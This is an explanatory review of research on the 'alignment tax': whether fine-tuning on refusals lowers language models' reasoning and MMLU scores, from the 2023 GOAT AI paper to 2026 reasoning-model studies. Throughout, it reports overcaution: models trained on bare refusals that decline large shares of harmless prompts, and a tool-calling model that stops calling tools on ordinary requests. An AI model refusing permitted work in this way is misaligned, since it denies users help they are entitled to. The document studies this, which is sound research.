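The gap may have been due to chance. If it was real, something about GOAT AI's data or training must have made refusals more damaging than they were in the later experiments.

The most obvious candidate is the share of refusals. A third is far more than the filter removed from Tülu 2, and more than the fifth that Jiang and colleagues added back. Their experiment makes it unlikely that MMLU scores simply fall as the share of refusals rises to a fifth, but it gives little evidence about higher shares. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment that kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of unsafe prompts from 0% to 100%. A share of 25% gave the best balance of safety, over-refusal and usefulness. However, this training took place before SFT and used documents that contained much more than refusals.

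*Learning rate* could matter too. Bekbayev and colleagues used 1e-4, which is five times the rate in the Tülu 2 experiment and twenty times the 5e-6 in Tülu 3. They trained both of their models at this rate, so it can't have caused the gap by itself, but it could have magnified the effect of the refusals. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this for safety training of models that can already reason. High learning rates markedly lowered reasoning scores, while the amount of safety data made no difference. Bianchi and colleagues also used 1e-4 and saw no loss, but they used LoRA, which generally tolerates higher rates because it doesn't change the original weights.

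Researchers have tested *answer quality* mostly through its effect on over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues paired harmful requests with detailed refusals that explained the problem and often suggested an alternative, whereas Bekbayev and colleagues described the refusals in their data as nearly empty of information. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of safety answer. With bare refusals, the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 48% to 16% as the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. With answers that gave only the reasons for concern, the share stayed near 70% up to 1,024 examples. *Safety Tax* (2025) and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both report that answer quality also affects reasoning scores when safety training follows reasoning training.

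*Contradictory refusals* are a plausible cause, but there is very little direct evidence for this. Bianchi and colleagues examined a model trained on Guanaco, one of the two datasets in the 2023 paper. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for the Alpaca model, so the data evidently contained some refusals. But the model often warned that something might be illegal and then explained how to do it. Training on such answers could well confuse a model. Jiang and colleagues deleted contradictory and ordinary refusals together, so we can't tell from their scores how much each kind mattered.

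Refusals of harmless requests best explain the 2023 paper's results. Bekbayev and colleagues believed that the prompts behind the deleted answers were often acceptable. If so, their data trained the model to dodge ordinary questions, whereas the safety data in the later experiments mostly trained models to refuse harmful ones and included proper answers to harmless requests. Shu and colleagues did train on refusals of harmless questions, but their model was too weak for any damage to show up on MMLU.

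*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained models in separate stages to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general capability, while the reverse order preserved it. Refusals can therefore damage a capable model under some conditions. But GOAT AI mixed its refusals into ordinary chat instead of training on them in a separate stage. A direct test would add refusals of harmless questions to a general mixture, keep the amount of training fixed, and use a model that scores high enough on MMLU for a drop to be visible.

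## How does the finding stand in the debate over the alignment tax?

The paper seems to have had very little influence on the debate over the alignment tax. Bekbayev and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 25 August 2023, and no journal or conference appears to have published it since. Three years later, its Hugging Face page had no comments, no linked datasets and one linked model, presumably GOAT AI's own.

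Researchers studying the same problem in newer models start from other work. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* traces the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of it, which focused on RLHF. Bekbayev and colleagues did not use the term "alignment tax" and presented their result as a lesson about cleaning data.

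### Filtering refusals out of open datasets

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists were already taking open datasets of ChatGPT conversations, dropping the conversations in which ChatGPT declined or moralized, and fine-tuning LLaMA models on the rest. They called these models "uncensored".

Eric Hartford, who released several of them, gave the reasons in a blog post that May. He argued that ChatGPT's refusals carry one culture's values and get in the way of legitimate uses such as writing fiction. He also argued that people should decide what software on their own computers does, and that developers who want to add their own safety rules need a model without someone else's built in. His argument was mostly about control, and Bekbayev and colleagues added the claim that the same kind of filtering raises reasoning scores.

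*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) shows why developers filter refusals out of training data and what they can lose by doing so. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using public data that contained refusals. The base model called a tool on all 400 simple test requests, but the fine-tuned model did so on only 26. Fine-tuning on the same data with the refusals filtered out brought the number back to 400. However, the resulting model also called a tool on 60 of 240 requests that none of the available tools fitted, 33 more than the base model, because the filter had also removed examples of correct declining. The 2023 paper's tests couldn't have detected a side effect like this, since none of them rewards a model for declining.

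### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have shown much larger losses. Developers teach them to do this with extra training, which often weakens a model's earlier safety training, so they add more safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues measured how much this added safety training lowers reasoning scores.

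Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on the same Qwen model, were each trained for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from either of two datasets. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. The other, taken from the SafeChain collection, gave long reasoning before the answer.

The main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training on the short refusals it averaged 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen model had scored before any reasoning training. After training on the refusals with reasoning, it averaged 56.3%. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with the short refusals and to 30.8% with those that included reasoning. The short refusals therefore improved safety more but also lowered test scores more.

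Reasoning scores sometimes fell without any gain in safety. Training LIMO-32B on the SafeChain data lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. "Tax" is a slightly misleading name for such a loss, because it suggests that the model becomes safer in return.

Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone after the reasoning training, so the last stage had no examples of working through a hard problem. Five passes over examples with a one-line thought could easily weaken the model's ability to do so. In the 2023 experiment, GOAT AI mixed its refusals into general chat data, and Llama 2 hadn't been trained to reason at length in the first place. The large losses in *Safety Tax* therefore don't confirm the 2023 result.

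*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measured how mixing helpful examples with refusals affects over-refusal. Five models trained on refusals alone were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 to 30 training steps. Adding helpful examples made them selective again. One of them, the Arabic model ALLaM, refused 28% of harmless prompts when refusals made up 30% of the data, and 18% when they made up 5%. The 30% mixture is close to GOAT AI's "about a third", which suggests that its "aligned" model may have over-refused too, although the models and prompts are very different.

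### How much depends on the data and the training?

The main evidence against a general safety tax comes from *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, where reasoning scores stayed stable however much safety data the researchers used. But they varied the amount, from 100 to 2,000 examples, only on a 7-billion-parameter model whose scores were unusually hard to lower. It averaged 58.4% on mathematics and coding both before safety training and after training on a fixed refusal with an empty chain of thought. The same refusals lowered Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 66.8%, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 73.5% to 54.4%. When the safety data included some reasoning, neither of these larger models lost more than 3.4 points.

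The damage from bare refusals was also uneven. Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics score barely changed. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 40 points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, while its coding improved slightly. General damage to reasoning would probably have lowered scores in both subjects. Perhaps each model learned to skip its thinking on some kinds of question, but this can't be determined from the scores alone. Over-refusal doesn't seem to be the cause, since the two models refused only 3–4% of harmless XSTest prompts.

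In 2026, two groups tried to reduce the tax by making safety answers sound more like the model being trained. The first, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, asked the model to restate each thought and answer from an existing safety dataset in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. Training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal dataset lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training it on the rewritten version gave a reasoning score of 48.7%, and its average on three safety tests was only slightly lower than with the original dataset, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%.

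They also found that adding more of the original safety data moved the model further from its starting distribution and lowered its reasoning scores, which seems to contradict the stable scores from 2025. The training settings may explain this. Both this group and Huang and colleagues updated all the model's weights at a learning rate of 5e-5, ten times the rate that worked best in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*.

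Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the model write its own safety data. They put a note before each harmful prompt saying that it was harmful and should be refused, then recorded the model's reasoning and refusal. After a separate safety classifier removed unsafe answers, they trained the model on the rest and on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, while harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

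Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using a model's own answers. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to some prompt, and α the probability that an answer drawn from p passes the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to the answers that pass. For any distribution r over passing answers,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the same whatever safe data a developer chooses. The second is zero only when r = p⁺, so the model's own safe answers ask it to change the least. The note telling it to refuse shifts the answers somewhat, and Lee and colleagues derive a limit on that shift.

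The distance between the training data and a model's own output doesn't settle how well the model will reason after training. Qwen3-1.7B did lose 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it was trained on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, which supports a link between distance and lost accuracy. Other results in the same study don't fit as well. STAR-1, a dataset with another model's reasoning, was much less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own answers, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55. Yet the model scored 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own answers, compared with 64.9% before training.

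The table below gives average reasoning scores from these four studies. Each study used its own set of tests, so the scores are comparable mainly within a row.

| Model | Before safety training | Short refusals | Refusals with reasoning from other models | Answers written or reworded by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 | Not tested |
| s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 21.1–40.7 | 42.3–48.7 |
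| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 66.8 | 76.6–80.0 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 54.4 | 73.0–75.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9–75.9 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 62.9–64.5 | 67.6 |

The last two rows come from Lee and colleagues, who found far less harm from short refusals. Training on DirectRefusal did not lower any of their seven models' scores by more than 5 points. They used LoRA for all their training, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The short refusals barely reduced Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy but raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 0.8% to 32%. A model can therefore over-refuse heavily and still reason well. The 2025 study found the reverse in its two larger models, which lost reasoning accuracy with little over-refusal.

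### The order of refusal training

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, chat models lost general ability, as measured by MMLU, when they learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals, in which a model declines questions it can't answer.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| Knowledge refusals, then safety refusals | 61.8 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
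| Safety refusals, then knowledge refusals | 46.6 | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Both kinds shuffled together | 55.4 | 64.3 | 62.5 |

The last row is most relevant to the 2023 paper because the refusals were mixed into a single run. All three models lost between 5 and 9 points, more than the 3.7-point MMLU gap Bekbayev and colleagues reported.

The researchers also counted refusals on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When Llama learned safety refusals first, its correct answers fell from 63% to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from 20% to 8%. The model lost points because it declined to answer more often, with refusals rising from 17% to 50%.

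Training on knowledge refusals alone cut Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 65.5% to 42.3%, and the safety training that followed raised it to 66.6%. Safety data is unlikely to have retaught the model arithmetic, so the ability probably survived the refusal training. If refusals did lower the scores of GOAT AI's "aligned" model, its reasoning ability may well have survived too.

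### Is the cost inherent?

Some researchers think the alignment tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, and adds that a slight loss remained even with methods meant to reduce it. This definition doesn't prove that the loss is inevitable, but people who hold this view can cite *Safety Tax* and point out that s1.1-7B was still 9 points short after its refusals had been reworded.

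The results from Lee and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. Their seven models became much safer on average, and changes in their reasoning scores ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3.5.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a loss is unavoidable. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together and worked out what the safety part of one small update costs. To a first approximation, the loss in reasoning performance is

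−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where η is the learning rate and g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. The cost is positive only when the two gradients point in conflicting directions. When they do, Sun and colleagues subtract the part of g_s that conflicts with g_r, and they report better safety without a loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training data. They also acknowledge that a severe conflict leaves little of the safety gradient, so some of the cost could come back as weaker safety training.

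"The Poison of Alignment" (2023) provides almost no evidence that alignment inherently reduces capability. Bekbayev and colleagues measured only reasoning, and they would have needed to measure safety too to show a trade-off.

A second view is that the alignment tax comes from poor or badly matched data and from careless training. The rewriting experiment, the swap between models and the effect of training order all support this. "The Poison of Alignment" (2023) is closest to this view, since it criticizes the refusals it removed as uninformative and often given in response to acceptable prompts. But its experiment only deleted refusals and didn't test better ones, so it can't show whether refusals in general lowered reasoning scores or only the bad ones in its data did.

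People who hold a third view, that the cost is negligible in a well-built mixture, can cite the experiments with Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and small LLaMA models, as well as the stable scores from 2025. They could accept the 2023 result and still hold this view, because nobody designed GOAT AI's mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, which came with the chat data. The shuffled run in the training-order study is harder for them to explain, since it used stronger models and a low learning rate of 2e-6 and still lowered MMLU. Their best reply is that the run combined only two datasets, both meant to teach a model when to refuse and when to answer, and so was much narrower than a broad instruction mixture.
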